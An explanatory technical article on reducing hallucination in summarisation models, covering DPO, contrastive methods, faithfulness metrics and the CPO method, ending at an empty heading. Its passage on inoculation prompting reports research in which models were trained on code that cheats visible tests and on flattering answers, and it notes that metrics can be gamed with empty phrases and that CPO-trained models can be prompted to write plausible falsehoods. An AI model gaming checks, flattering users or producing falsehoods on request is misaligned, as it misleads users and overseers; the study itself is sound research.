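# Training summarisation models to prefer faithful over unfaithful summaries

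## Hallucination in summaries and how direct preference optimisation works

Abstractive summarisation means writing a short text, in new words, that keeps the main content of a longer document. Language models do this fluently, but they also add things the document doesn't contain, such as a first name, a date, or a cause where the document reports only a sequence of events. Researchers call such content hallucination. It does the most damage when people read the summary instead of the document, as they may with a medical record or a court judgment.

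One way to reduce hallucination is to train the model on pairs of summaries of the same document, one faithful and one unfaithful. Training increases the probability of the faithful summary relative to the unfaithful one. Developers often use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning. The older method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains only on good examples, so it doesn't show the model which summaries to avoid.

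### Faithful and factual

A summary is faithful if the document it summarises (the source) supports every statement in it, and factual if every statement in it is true. Many papers call faithfulness "factual consistency", which can cause confusion because a summary can have either property without the other. For example, a summary that repeats an error from the source can be faithful without being factual. If a summary adds a true fact that the source never mentions, it is unfaithful even if everything in it is true.

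Unfaithful content comes in two kinds. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the usual current definitions: an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one adds content that the source doesn't support, however plausible it may look by itself. Take this invented source:

> The ferry Aurora left Bergen on Monday with 210 passengers. Engineers had repaired its engine over the weekend.

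| Summary | Status |
|---|---|
| The Aurora sailed from Bergen on Monday after engine repairs. | Faithful |
| The Aurora sailed from Bergen on Sunday after engine repairs. | Intrinsic hallucination: the source gives Monday |
| The Aurora sailed from Bergen, Norway's second-largest city, on Monday. | Extrinsic hallucination: true of Bergen, but absent from the source |

Real cases can be harder to classify than the ferry example. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which did much to establish the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", distinguishes them by where the material came from. In one of its examples, a summary calls Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". The article mentions Khan and the mayoralty but doesn't confirm that he ever held the office. The paper classes this error as intrinsic because the summary wrongly recombines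 terms from the article, but a strict test of contradiction might well class it as extrinsic.

Researchers also disagree about whether true additions are faults. Maynez and colleagues thought them acceptable where they make a better summary, as when a sports report draws on knowledge of the game. Other researchers label such content separately, as "world knowledge" in one annotation scheme and "benign" in another. Training for faithfulness is stricter and treats the remark about Norway's second-largest city as an error. One argument for this stricter rule is that a checker needs only the source, not an encyclopaedia. Another is that the rule excluded little useful content, at least with the models of 2020. When Maynez and colleagues had annotators look up the extrinsic additions that models made, over 90% were wrong.

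### What supervised fine-tuning leaves undone

In SFT, developers collect sources, each with a reference summary (the model answer that a dataset supplies), and adjust the model to make each reference more probable. For a source $x$ and a reference $y$ with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$ the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability for the next token given the source and the reference up to that point.

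Most reference summaries in this line of work come from three datasets. XSum pairs 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries by the journalists who wrote the articles. CNN/DailyMail (CNN/DM) pairs news articles from the two outlets with their multi-sentence story highlights. TL;DR pairs Reddit posts with short summaries by the posters.

The SFT loss has no term that specifically penalises errors. Suppose the reference is the faithful ferry summary. Training raises the probability of "The Aurora sailed from Bergen on", which is also how the summary with the wrong day begins. At the next word, training raises the probability of "Monday" and lowers that of "Sunday", but only as it lowers that of every other word in the vocabulary, not because "Sunday" is false. The wrong summary may even end up more probable than before, if the gain on the first six words outweighs the loss on the seventh.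 Cao and Wang (2021) point out in *CLIFF* that training on references does not guarantee that a model will distinguish references from incorrect summaries.

The references are also often unfaithful, and SFT trains the model to imitate them. Maynez and colleagues sampled 500 XSum test articles and gave each reference to three trained annotators. In 76.9% of the references, all three marked at least one word as hallucinated. Extrinsic content appeared in 73.1% and intrinsic in 7.4%. The unsupported details may still be true, because an XSum reference is the sentence that introduces the article, and journalists put names, places and dates there that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the references were factual and didn't check them. But a model trained on such pairs learns that a good summary contains details with no basis in the source, which it then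 has to supply itself.

The same annotators marked the output of four models trained on XSum. Extrinsic hallucination appeared in 63.3% to 71.5% of the models' summaries, a little below the rate in the references, which is consistent with the models imitating their training references. Intrinsic hallucination appeared in 16.9% to 19.9%, more than twice the references' rate. Imitation can't explain that gap, so cleaner references alone would probably not close it.

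Later models hallucinate less on ordinary articles, but they still do it. Cao and Wang had annotators mark errors in XSum summaries from two stronger pretrained models, BART and PEGASUS. Even excluding true additions that Wikipedia could confirm, 58.7% of BART's summaries and 44.0% of PEGASUS's contained an extrinsic error. *FaithBench* (2024) is a benchmark of human-annotated summaries by ten large language models from eight families. Annotators judged only 203 of its 750 summaries fully consistent with the source, going by the counts in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark consists of articles on which automatic detectors disagreed, so this result doesn't estimate the everyday rate, but it does mean there were still plenty of hard cases to train on.

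### Training against errors before DPO

Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2020, is the most direct way to penalise errors in the loss. It keeps the usual term that raises the probability of good text and adds a penalty, $-\log(1-p)$, that grows with the probability $p$ of an unwanted token. Researchers first used it against repeated words and then against whole sentences, such as replies that contradict earlier turns in a dialogue. In summarisation, it lowers the probability of the tokens in a summary known to be unfaithful.

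Cao and Wang's CLIFF (2021) compares summaries with one another instead. For each article, it builds a set of correct summaries and a set of erroneous ones. The correct set contains the reference and a paraphrase made by translating the reference into German and back. The model turns each summary into a vector, and a contrastive loss pulls the vectors of correct summaries together and pushes them away from those of erroneous ones. CLIFF adds this loss to the SFT loss with equal weight.

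Most of the work in CLIFF went into making the errors, and the trade-offs that Cao and Wang describe apply to any method that needs bad summaries:

- Swapping a name in the reference for another of the same type from the article is cheap and needs no trained model, but it yields only intrinsic errors.
- Masking a name or a relation and letting a language model fill the gap, without sight of the article, yields extrinsic errors. These can drift so far off topic that a summariser spots them easily and learns little.
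- Cutting the reference off before a name and letting a summariser that has read the article finish the sentence keeps to the topic. The result is still an edited reference and may differ from what models really write.
- Taking a summariser's own output and keeping the summaries in which it gave low probability to a name or number captures natural errors. In one such output the model had assigned a probability of 0.10 to the start of "Manchester City", which was wrong, and 0.92 to "Wayne" in "Wayne Rooney", which was true although absent from the article.

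Cao and Wang report that, on XSum and CNN/DM, CLIFF produced more factual summaries than unlikelihood training on the same erroneous summaries. They measured factuality with an automatic method based on question answering, and human judges also found that CLIFF corrected more errors. The approach may not scale to larger models. In *SCOPE*, Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) report that contrastive losses on a model's internal vectors helped models of around 500 million parameters but didn't appear to help models that were much larger.

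Reinforcement learning was the other route. The model writes a summary, a scorer assigns it a number, and training raises the probability of summaries that score well. To score faithfulness, a natural choice is an entailment classifier, a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Maynez and colleagues trace an entailment reward to work from 2018, and note that nobody had evaluated whether such rewards made summaries more faithful. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) describes a summariser trained with factuality rewards and evaluated with automatic faithfulness tools, and Roit and colleagues used entailment rewards in 2023. The weakness of such a reward is that a model can score perfectly by copying out the source's first sentence, which the source always entails.

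### The DPO loss

DPO starts from the same goal as reinforcement learning and gets there without the scorer or the sampling. The standard goal is to maximise a reward $r(x,y)$ while keeping the trained model $\pi_\theta$ close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage, usually after SFT. A number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. Rafailov and colleagues begin from a known result, that the best possible model for this goal has the form

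$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

In words: take the reference model's probability for each summary, multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over all possible summaries. But one can turn the equation round and solve for the reward:

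$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Next comes a model of preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers summary $y_w$ to summary $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between two rewards matters here. Both summaries have the same source, so the awkward $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears twice and cancels. What remains is a loss that needs nothing beyond the two models and a set of preference pairs:

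$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen summary, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. The log-ratio $\rho(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ measures how much the probability of a summary has changed since training began. It is zero if the probability has not changed and positive if it has risen. The expression inside $\sigma$ is the margin, which is $\beta$ times how much more the log-probability of the chosen summary has risen than that of the rejected one.

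The gradient, along which training moves the model's parameters, shows what a single pair does. Writing $\hat r(x,y)$ for $\beta\,\rho(y)$, it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Each training step moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, so the term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ raises the probability of the chosen summary, and $-\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ lowers that of the rejected one, which SFT never does. The factor $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly. It shrinks as the margin in favour of the chosen summary grows, so pairs that the model already separates well have little further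 effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model's output degenerate.

Because of the difference in the gradient, what the model learns about faithfulness depends heavily on how developers make the pairs. The ferry summaries that differ only in "Monday" and "Sunday" have the same first six words, with the same probabilities, so the contributions of those words cancel exactly. The pair's whole effect comes from the seventh word and what follows it. When two summaries differ in length, style and topic as well as in faithfulness, the model may learn any of those differences.

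#### A worked example

At the start of training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both log-ratios are 0, the margin is 0, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = \log 2 \approx 0.693$. If, after some training, the chosen summary has a log-ratio of $+2$ and the rejected one $-3$, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is $0.1 \times 2 - 0.1 \times (-3) = 0.5$. Since $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.622$, the loss has fallen to about 0.474. The chosen summary is about 7.4 times as probable as at the start of training ($e^2$), and the rejected one is about a twentieth as probable ($e^{-3}$).

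Now suppose instead that the log-ratios are $-1$ and $-6$.

| | Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| Both fall | −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.38 |

The margin is again $-0.1 + 0.6 = 0.5$, so the loss and the weight are the same. But the chosen summary's probability has dropped to about 37% of its starting value, and the rejected summary's has fallen further. The probability that both have lost must have gone to other texts, and the loss doesn't depend on which ones. They could be better summaries than either of the pair, or hallucinations of a kind that no pair covered. Experimenters have seen chosen summaries lose probability in this way during training for faithfulness. A falling DPO loss therefore doesn't prove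 that a model writes better summaries, and one has to generate some and check them.

In the original recipe, human raters created the pairs by comparing two outputs of the SFT model. Raters who pick the summary they like better may reward detail or fluency and overlook whether the source supports it, so developers who want faithfulness generally need another way to choose between summaries. The DPO loss is the same whether the label comes from a person, an automatic measure, or the way the summary was made.

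### Measuring faithfulness

The evidence for any of these methods is only as good as the measure behind it, and the common measures fail in different ways.

ROUGE-L scores a summary by the length of the longest sequence of words it shares, in order, with the reference summary, without comparing the summary to the source. With the faithful ferry summary as the reference, the version with the wrong day shares nine of ten words and scores 0.9. "Engineers fixed the ferry before it left Bergen" is just as faithful as the reference but scores about 0.22. On XSum, hallucination can even raise the score when a model happens to guess an unsupported detail that the reference also contains. Maynez and colleagues found a correlation of 0.162 between ROUGE-L and human judgments of faithfulness, against 0.431 for a simple entailment classifier. ROUGE-L is still useful for guarding against summaries that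 keep to the source by saying almost nothing.

FactCC, SummaC and AlignScore compare the summary with the source. All three are based on natural language inference, which tests whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. FactCC is a classifier trained on text with artificial alterations such as name swaps. Cao and Wang's comments on swaps suggest that it would be weaker on extrinsic additions than on contradictions, but this is only an inference. The other two compare smaller pieces of text, as *Divide-Prompt-Refine* (2026) explains. SummaC scores every summary sentence against every source sentence for entailment and then combines the scores; its "Conv" variant learns how to combine them. AlignScore uses a model trained on 4.7 million examples from seven tasks. It cuts the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, scores each summary sentence against every chunk, keeps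 the best score for each sentence, and averages these scores.

That last step, averaging, can hide errors. If three sentences score 0.95 and a fourth, which is false, scores 0.05, the average is 0.73, even though the false sentence makes the summary unfaithful. Adding safe sentences can also raise the average, and Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, found a similar effect. Adding an unrelated sentence from the source to an unfaithful summary often raised scores as much as correcting the error did. Even appending an empty phrase about what "the document discusses" raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15 for SummaC-Conv, AlignScore and two other measures. In one example, which they say they picked for effect, a sentence stating that the summary contains the document's information raised AlignScore from 0.33 to 0.76. SummaC-Conv also gave no higher score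 to summaries after people had corrected them. These flaws matter more for training than for ordinary evaluation, because a model trained to score highly may learn such tricks by itself.

Measures of factual consistency are less reliable on long documents. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, rewrote summaries while preserving their meaning, and the scores of six measures changed when they should have stayed the same. AlignScore dropped sharply on paraphrased and condensed summaries of European human-rights judgments, while SummaC shifted more moderately.

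Tamber and colleagues compared these tools' verdicts with human labels on four datasets. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faithful summaries and the share of unfaithful summaries classified correctly, so random guessing scores 50%. The larger version of AlignScore reached 72.7% on summaries from older fine-tuned models but only 50.3% on FaithBench, and it averaged 58.3% across the four. It did somewhat better, 65.2%, when they first split the summaries into single claims. This is a harsh test for AlignScore because it reduces a graded score to a yes-or-no verdict. A measure that misjudges many individual summaries can still rank two systems correctly when its scores are averaged over thousands. But small gains in AlignScore on the output of modern models are weak evidence of better faithfulness on their own, and weaker still if the method also used AlignScore to pick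 its training pairs.

LLM judges, which are language models prompted to score or compare summaries, did better in the same test. The best of them, GPT-4o, averaged 77.4%. Judges have improved since. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the human labels on 86% to 89% of summaries in two older benchmarks, SummEval and QAGS-C. The 86% to 88% agreement on QAGS-C is stronger evidence of the judges' accuracy, because about half of its summaries contain a hallucination. In SummEval, 81.6% of the summaries are labelled "consistent", so a judge that approved every summary would score nearly as well.

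Ramprasad and Wallace's judge, GPT-4o-mini, was also the hardest of their measures to fool with empty phrases, but it sometimes favoured unfaithful summaries that were factually true. They altered sources to contradict common knowledge and gave the judge two summaries of each, one supported by the altered source and one that was true of the world but unsupported by the source. The judge scored the unsupported summary higher in about 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the sources were unaltered. Although the share is small, the judge was partly measuring factuality instead of faithfulness in the cases where the two diverge.

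Good overall agreement with people doesn't rule out this sort of bias. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) found that five judges agreed with crowd annotators on 71.5% to 84.2% of pairwise comparisons and detected no systematic errors in their orderings. But in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), two judges scored the same texts, including some that models had written from counterfactual input, and differed on how much that input reduced faithfulness. It lowered one judge's scores by 0.049 points, about one percent of the scale, and the other's by 0.177, enough to support a claim about the models that the first judge's scores would not. The harsher judge's bias was not apparent from its agreement with the human annotators, whose scores it matched to within one point 80.9% of the time.

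All these comparisons treat human labels as the truth, but the labels can be wrong. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether annotators who give one verdict per summary really fail it for a single bad sentence. Five language models judged each sentence separately on four benchmarks, and the paper compared the average and the minimum of those judgments with the human verdict. On two benchmarks, the average tracked the human label better than the minimum did for all five models; on the other two, it did so for three of the five. People seem to pass summaries that are mostly right. An annotator rechecked sentences that all five models had rejected in summaries that people had passed, and found that between 50% and 89% of them were unfaithful, depending on the benchmark. A measure that averages, as AlignScore does, can therefore agree with human labels because it is lenient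 in the same way.

Atasoy and colleagues raised a similar doubt using a different method. Two of the paper's authors re-judged cases in which both of the study's models contradicted the benchmark label, and they sided with the models 71% of the time on QAGS-C and 87% on SummEval. They could see the models' written reasons as they decided, so they may have reversed some labels because the reasons were persuasive rather than because the labels were wrong.

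## Contrastive Preference Optimization: training one model under two opposite instructions

DPO needs two summaries of the same source, one better than the other, and developers have to find or make those pairs. *Improving Factual Consistency of News Summarization by Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Feng, Fan and colleagues, 2024) proposed Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), a method that works with single summaries. CPO trains one model under two opposite instructions, one asking for a summary consistent with the article and the other for an inconsistent one. The model learns to produce faithful summaries in response to the first instruction and false sentences in response to the second. After training, users give it only the first instruction.

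### The LESSON dataset

Feng and colleagues thought that the errors in earlier training data differed from those large language models make. Cao and Wang had created many of their errors by swapping names or masking words in reference summaries, but large language models seldom confuse names. They more often state speculation as fact, present a sequence of events as cause and effect, or add a plausible detail that isn't in the article. Such errors are hard to create by editing, so Feng and colleagues collected real ones. They had twelve language models, from ChatGLM-6B to GPT-4, summarise articles from XSum and CNN/DM, then removed summaries that exceeded the length limit, broke off mid-sentence, mixed languages or contained emojis. The resulting dataset, LESSON, has 6,166 XSum summaries and 4,114 CNN/DM summaries. They average 35 words on XSum and 70 on CNN/DM, compared with 23 and 52 for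 the reference summaries.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 labelled the summaries sentence by sentence. A single label for a whole summary would mark its true sentences as false along with the false one. Labels on single words would be more precise, but an error can begin before the word that looks wrong. A model writes one word at a time and can't revise earlier words, so a harmless-looking qualifier may commit it to a false ending.

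Each labeller saw the article and the numbered sentences of the summary, and listed the inconsistent ones. A sentence counted as false if either labeller flagged it. For a two-sentence summary about football's Confederation Cup, GPT-4 flagged only the second sentence and ChatGPT flagged both, so both counted as false. A summary counted as faithful only if it had no false sentences. 57% of the XSum summaries and 67% of the CNN/DM summaries were faithful, although the prompt had asked the models for consistent summaries.

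To check the labels, Feng and colleagues obtained human judgments of 160 summaries. The combined labels reached a balanced accuracy of 76.7%, while either labeller alone stayed below 70%. The best of the older automatic measures, a question-answering method called QAFactEval, reached 64.2%. Combining the flags catches more errors but also mislabels more true sentences, which CPO then uses as examples of inconsistency. Feng and colleagues accepted the extra false flags because they expected strict labels to teach the model more rigorous wording.

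The 76.7% figure has a margin of error of six or seven points either way if the sample held similar numbers of faithful and faulty summaries. It may also not carry over to other material, since *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that the balanced accuracy of language-model judges varied greatly between datasets. Newer models would probably label better. When an annotator checked 492 summary sentences for *Averaging Bias* (2026), Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on about 10% to 14% of them, depending on the benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model, disagreed on up to 28.6%. These are plain error rates for sentences, so they aren't directly comparable with a balanced accuracy for summaries.

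### The two instructions

Both instructions follow the text of the article. The contextual instruction is "Write a summary consistent with the above article in no more than 40 words". The internal instruction has "inconsistent" in place of "consistent" and is otherwise identical. (The word limit presumably changed for CNN/DM, where LESSON's summaries average 70 words.)

The names come from a theory about where hallucinations originate. A model summarising an article can draw on the article or on knowledge stored in its parameters during earlier training. On this theory, it hallucinates when stored knowledge enters a summary that should depend only on the article. Training under two instructions is meant to separate the two tendencies, so that a user can ask for one without the other.

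Feng and colleagues took the distinction from research on question answering. In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) trained an 11-billion-parameter model to give two answers to each question, one from a supplied passage and one from memory. They altered some of the training passages, for example by replacing "Ukraine" with "Brazil" in a passage about the country that borders both Belarus and Romania. The correct answers were then "Brazil" from the passage and "Ukraine" from memory. Other passages were empty or irrelevant, and for these the model had to reply that the passage gave no answer.

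Training a model to give two answers, one from the passage and one from memory, made it more faithful to the passage, but the gain came from training on altered passages, and adding the answer from memory made almost no difference. On altered passages, an ordinarily trained model gave the passage's answer 66.8% of the time, and the model trained to give both answers did so 84.9% of the time. A model trained on the same passages to give only the passage's answer scored 85.0%. If summarisation works the same way, practice in writing inconsistent summaries won't by itself make the consistent ones more faithful.

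LESSON also tests the theory less directly than those altered passages did. When a model answers "Ukraine" although the passage gives "Brazil", the answer must have come from memory. A false sentence in LESSON could come from memory or just as easily from a misreading of the article. CPO trains on both under the internal instruction, so in practice the instruction teaches the model to make whatever kinds of errors language models make.

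### The incentive and the penalty

For each summary, the loss looks at the probability of every relevant token twice, once under each instruction. Write $P_C(w)$ for the probability of a token $w$ under the contextual instruction, given the article and the preceding tokens, and $P_I(w)$ for its probability under the internal instruction. For a wholly faithful summary the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithful}} = -\sum_{w}\big[\log P_C(w) + \alpha \log\big(1 - P_I(w)\big)\big],$$

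and for a summary with at least one false sentence it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faulty}} = -\sum_{w\,\in\,\text{false sentences}}\big[\log P_I(w) + \alpha \log\big(1 - P_C(w)\big)\big].$$

In each bracket, the first term is the incentive, which raises the probability of text that fits the instruction, and the second is the penalty, which lowers the probability of text that violates it. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.05. Feng and colleagues print the loss without the minus signs, but minimising that version would make faithful summaries less probable under the contextual instruction, so the omission must be a notational error.

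| Text | Under the contextual instruction | Under the internal instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly faithful summary | Incentive, weight 1 | Penalty, weight 0.05 |
| False sentence in a faulty summary | Penalty, weight 0.05 | Incentive, weight 1 |
| True sentence in a faulty summary | No effect | No effect |

Suppose a summary of the ferry article reads "Engineers repaired the Aurora's engine over the weekend. The ferry left Bergen on Sunday." The first sentence is true and the second is false. Only the second enters the loss. The first is consistent with the article, so it would be a bad example for the internal instruction and shouldn't be penalised under the contextual one. Feng and colleagues could have rewarded it under the contextual instruction, but they left it out of the loss. It still affects training because it is part of the context when the model predicts the second sentence.

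Here is the calculation for one token of each kind, with invented probabilities.

| Token from | $P_C$ | $P_I$ | Incentive | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A faithful summary | 0.5 | 0.4 | $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$ | $-0.05 \log 0.6 = 0.026$ | 0.719 |
| A false sentence | 0.3 | 0.2 | $-\log 0.2 = 1.609$ | $-0.05 \log 0.7 = 0.018$ | 1.627 |

The incentive makes up almost all of the loss in both rows, and it also affects training much more than the penalty does. A model converts a raw score for each token into a probability $p$. The incentive pushes that score up with strength $1-p$, and the penalty pushes it down with strength $\alpha p$. For the faithful token, the upward push is 0.5 under the contextual instruction, and the downward push is 0.02 under the internal one. For the false token, the upward push is 0.8 under the internal instruction, and the downward push is 0.015 under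 the contextual one. The penalty's push can never exceed 0.05, so CPO is mostly supervised fine-tuning under two prompts, with a small correction from the penalty.

That correction has the same form as unlikelihood training, except that the same token can be rewarded under one instruction and penalised under the other. It also penalises words that are not themselves unfaithful. The words "The ferry left Bergen on" are penalised under the contextual instruction because "Sunday" follows them, although a faithful summary could begin the same way. In DPO, an opening shared by the two summaries cancels out, but CPO has no second summary to compare against. This may be one reason to keep $\alpha$ small, and Feng and colleagues did find that training methods that penalise hallucination gave less stable results than methods that only reward.

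### What changes when the pairs go

Unlike DPO, which contrasts two outputs under one prompt, CPO scores one output under two prompts. It can therefore use any summary that has sentence labels, even without a better or worse summary of the same article for comparison. CPO also needs no reference model, but without one, nothing in its loss limits how far the model moves from its starting point.

CPO avoids one weakness of the DPO loss, which can fall even while the chosen summary loses probability. CPO encourages faithful summaries through an ordinary SFT loss term, which rises if the faithful summary becomes less probable under the contextual instruction.

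Without pairs, though, the faithful and faulty summaries can differ in more than faithfulness. Two summaries of one article share their subject, and a developer can make them similar in length and style. LESSON's faithful and faulty summaries differ in who wrote them. By its published counts, ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote 3,250 of the 6,273 faithful summaries (about 52%) but only 661 of the 4,007 faulty ones (about 16%). Smaller open models wrote the rest. A model could thus learn to write like ChatGPT under the contextual instruction and like a 7-billion-parameter model under the internal one. Imitating a stronger writer might well improve its summaries, but that improvement would not show that the model had separated the article from its stored knowledge. ChatGPT and GPT-4 also labelled their own summaries, and any bias towards their own writing would have made the imbalance worse.

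### Why train on false sentences at all?

Nearly all of CPO's training on false sentences makes them more probable, which seems an odd way to reduce hallucination. The method relies on the model associating falsehoods with the word "inconsistent" and leaving them out when the word is absent. The risk is that the model also produces them under the contextual instruction, since the two prompts differ by two letters after a whole article of identical text.

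Two later papers, neither about summarisation, tested whether an instruction can confine bad behaviour in this way. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on bad answers under prompts that requested them, then tested the models under ordinary prompts. In one experiment, every training answer was a program that passed a visible test by hard-coding the result. Qwen-2-7B cheated less after training with prompts that requested such cheating than after training on the same programs without the request. With two of the four wordings tested, the model did better than before fine-tuning.

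Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment closer to CPO's mixture of good and bad examples in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, half in Spanish and half in French, and it then replied in Spanish about 60% of the time. In another run, they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before the Spanish half and added no instruction to the French half. When tested without the instruction, this model reliably replied in French. They suggest that the instruction makes Spanish answers less surprising, so training on them changes the model's general behaviour less.

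These results make CPO's approach more plausible, but they also suggest where it might fail. Wichers and colleagues found that the best instructions were generally those that already produced the bad behaviour before training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of their settings. The internal instruction may be weak by this test, because Feng and colleagues report that untrained models can't follow either of CPO's instructions and simply write a summary. Wording also mattered. In an experiment on flattery, replacing "Behave" with "Respond" in an instruction to behave as if the user's solution was correct made it much less effective.

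Early experiments by Wichers and colleagues suggested that the protection may also weaken with longer training. In two of their six models, training under such instructions made the model more willing to follow requests for the bad behaviour. CPO's objective includes this willingness, so anyone who can change the finished model's prompt can have it write plausible falsehoods about an article.

### Retraining the weakest layers

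Feng and colleagues add a second procedure, probing-based specific training, for choosing which parts of the model to train. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 32 in a typical model with 7 billion parameters. When Feng and colleagues trained all the layers, the consistency of the summaries rose and then fell quickly over the five epochs (passes through the training data). They wanted to train only the layers worst at telling faithful summaries from unfaithful ones.

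To find those layers they used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors to find out what information the vectors carry. Each epoch has four steps:

1. Give the model an article and the contextual instruction, followed by a summary that is either correct or incorrect.
2. At every layer, take the vector for the last token, and train a linear classifier to predict from it whether the summary is correct.
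3. Rank the layers by the accuracy of their classifiers and select the $k$ weakest.
4. Train only those $k$ layers on LESSON with the CPO loss, and then probe again for the next epoch.

The summaries for the probes come from DeFacto, a dataset that Liu, Deb and colleagues (2022) describe in *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback*. Annotators read 2,561 summaries that the PEGASUS model had written for XSum articles. They found errors in 1,821 and corrected those summaries with as few changes as possible. In one example, the BBC denies having faked a scene of snakes chasing an iguana. The summary names the programme as *Planet Earth II*, which the article doesn't mention, so the annotator removed the name.

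Middle layers usually gave the most accurate classifiers, while layers near the bottom and top did worse. Feng and colleagues treat low accuracy as a weakness that training should repair, but it may not be a defect. The bottom layers work close to the individual words, and comparing a summary with an entire article may take more processing than they have done.

Their test gives the selection rule only modest support. They trained Vicuna-7B with different choices of layers and had ChatGPT and GPT-4 score the consistency of its summaries from 0 to 1. Training the four weakest layers gave 0.81 from ChatGPT and 0.84 from GPT-4. Training four random layers gave slightly lower scores, 0.79 and 0.80. The judges disagreed about the four strongest layers, which gave 0.81 and 0.72. The number of layers mattered too, as training the 16 weakest gave only 0.74 and 0.77.

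Using DeFacto raises further difficulties. Its summaries come from PEGASUS, one of the older, smaller models whose errors Feng and colleagues consider unlike those of large language models, so a layer could do badly on DeFacto and still detect the errors in LESSON. The labels are noisy too. Liu and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, and found 0.53 for whether a summary contained any error and 0.19 for intrinsic errors. The corrected summaries are also shorter on average, partly because annotators often fixed extrinsic errors by deleting them. A classifier could therefore beat chance using a summary's length or the absence of a name, without comparing the summary with the article.

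CPO changed the probe results very little. Feng and colleagues also probed the attention heads, smaller units within each layer, before and after training. Average accuracy rose from 70.1% to 70.5% in LLaMA2-7B and from 68.6% to 70.6% in Vicuna-7B, with gains in between for Koala-7B and Tulu-7B. Gains this small hardly justify their description of the improvement as remarkable. If the summaries became much more faithful, most of that change probably came from something other than the information these probes measure.

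### The same article under both instructions

One published example uses an article about a stone memorial to a Mr Morgan, a well-known figure in Welsh fishing who once took Jimmy Carter on a fishing trip. His widow unveiled the memorial beside Llyn Egnant, one of the Teifi pools. Under the contextual instruction, the trained Vicuna-7B wrote that "a stone memorial has been unveiled on the banks of a Welsh lake" to commemorate a prominent fisherman who died last year, all of which the article supports.

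Under the internal instruction, the same model called Mr Morgan "a former fishing guide", moved the memorial to "the banks of a river in the Teifi Valley", and credited his widow with erecting it. LESSON was meant to capture subtle errors like these. They also look more like the result of careless reading than of stored knowledge. The "guide" is a reasonable guess from the trip with Carter, and the model could easily have turned the Teifi pools into a river.

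Other pairs follow the same pattern. In an article about a rugby player who re-signed with Bristol, the summary written under the internal instruction added that his contract ran until 2022, which the article doesn't say. In another, on the Tokyo Olympics, the internal summary said that Japan had already spent money that it was still going to spend. Feng and colleagues also fault a summary for saying that a photographer portrayed African students in India, because the article is about Africans in general. That error is doubtful, since the article says that he chose to focus on students. These are selected examples, so they show that the two instructions can produce different summaries, but not how often the internal one leads to a false statement or the contextual one avoids it.

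### Two methods with one name

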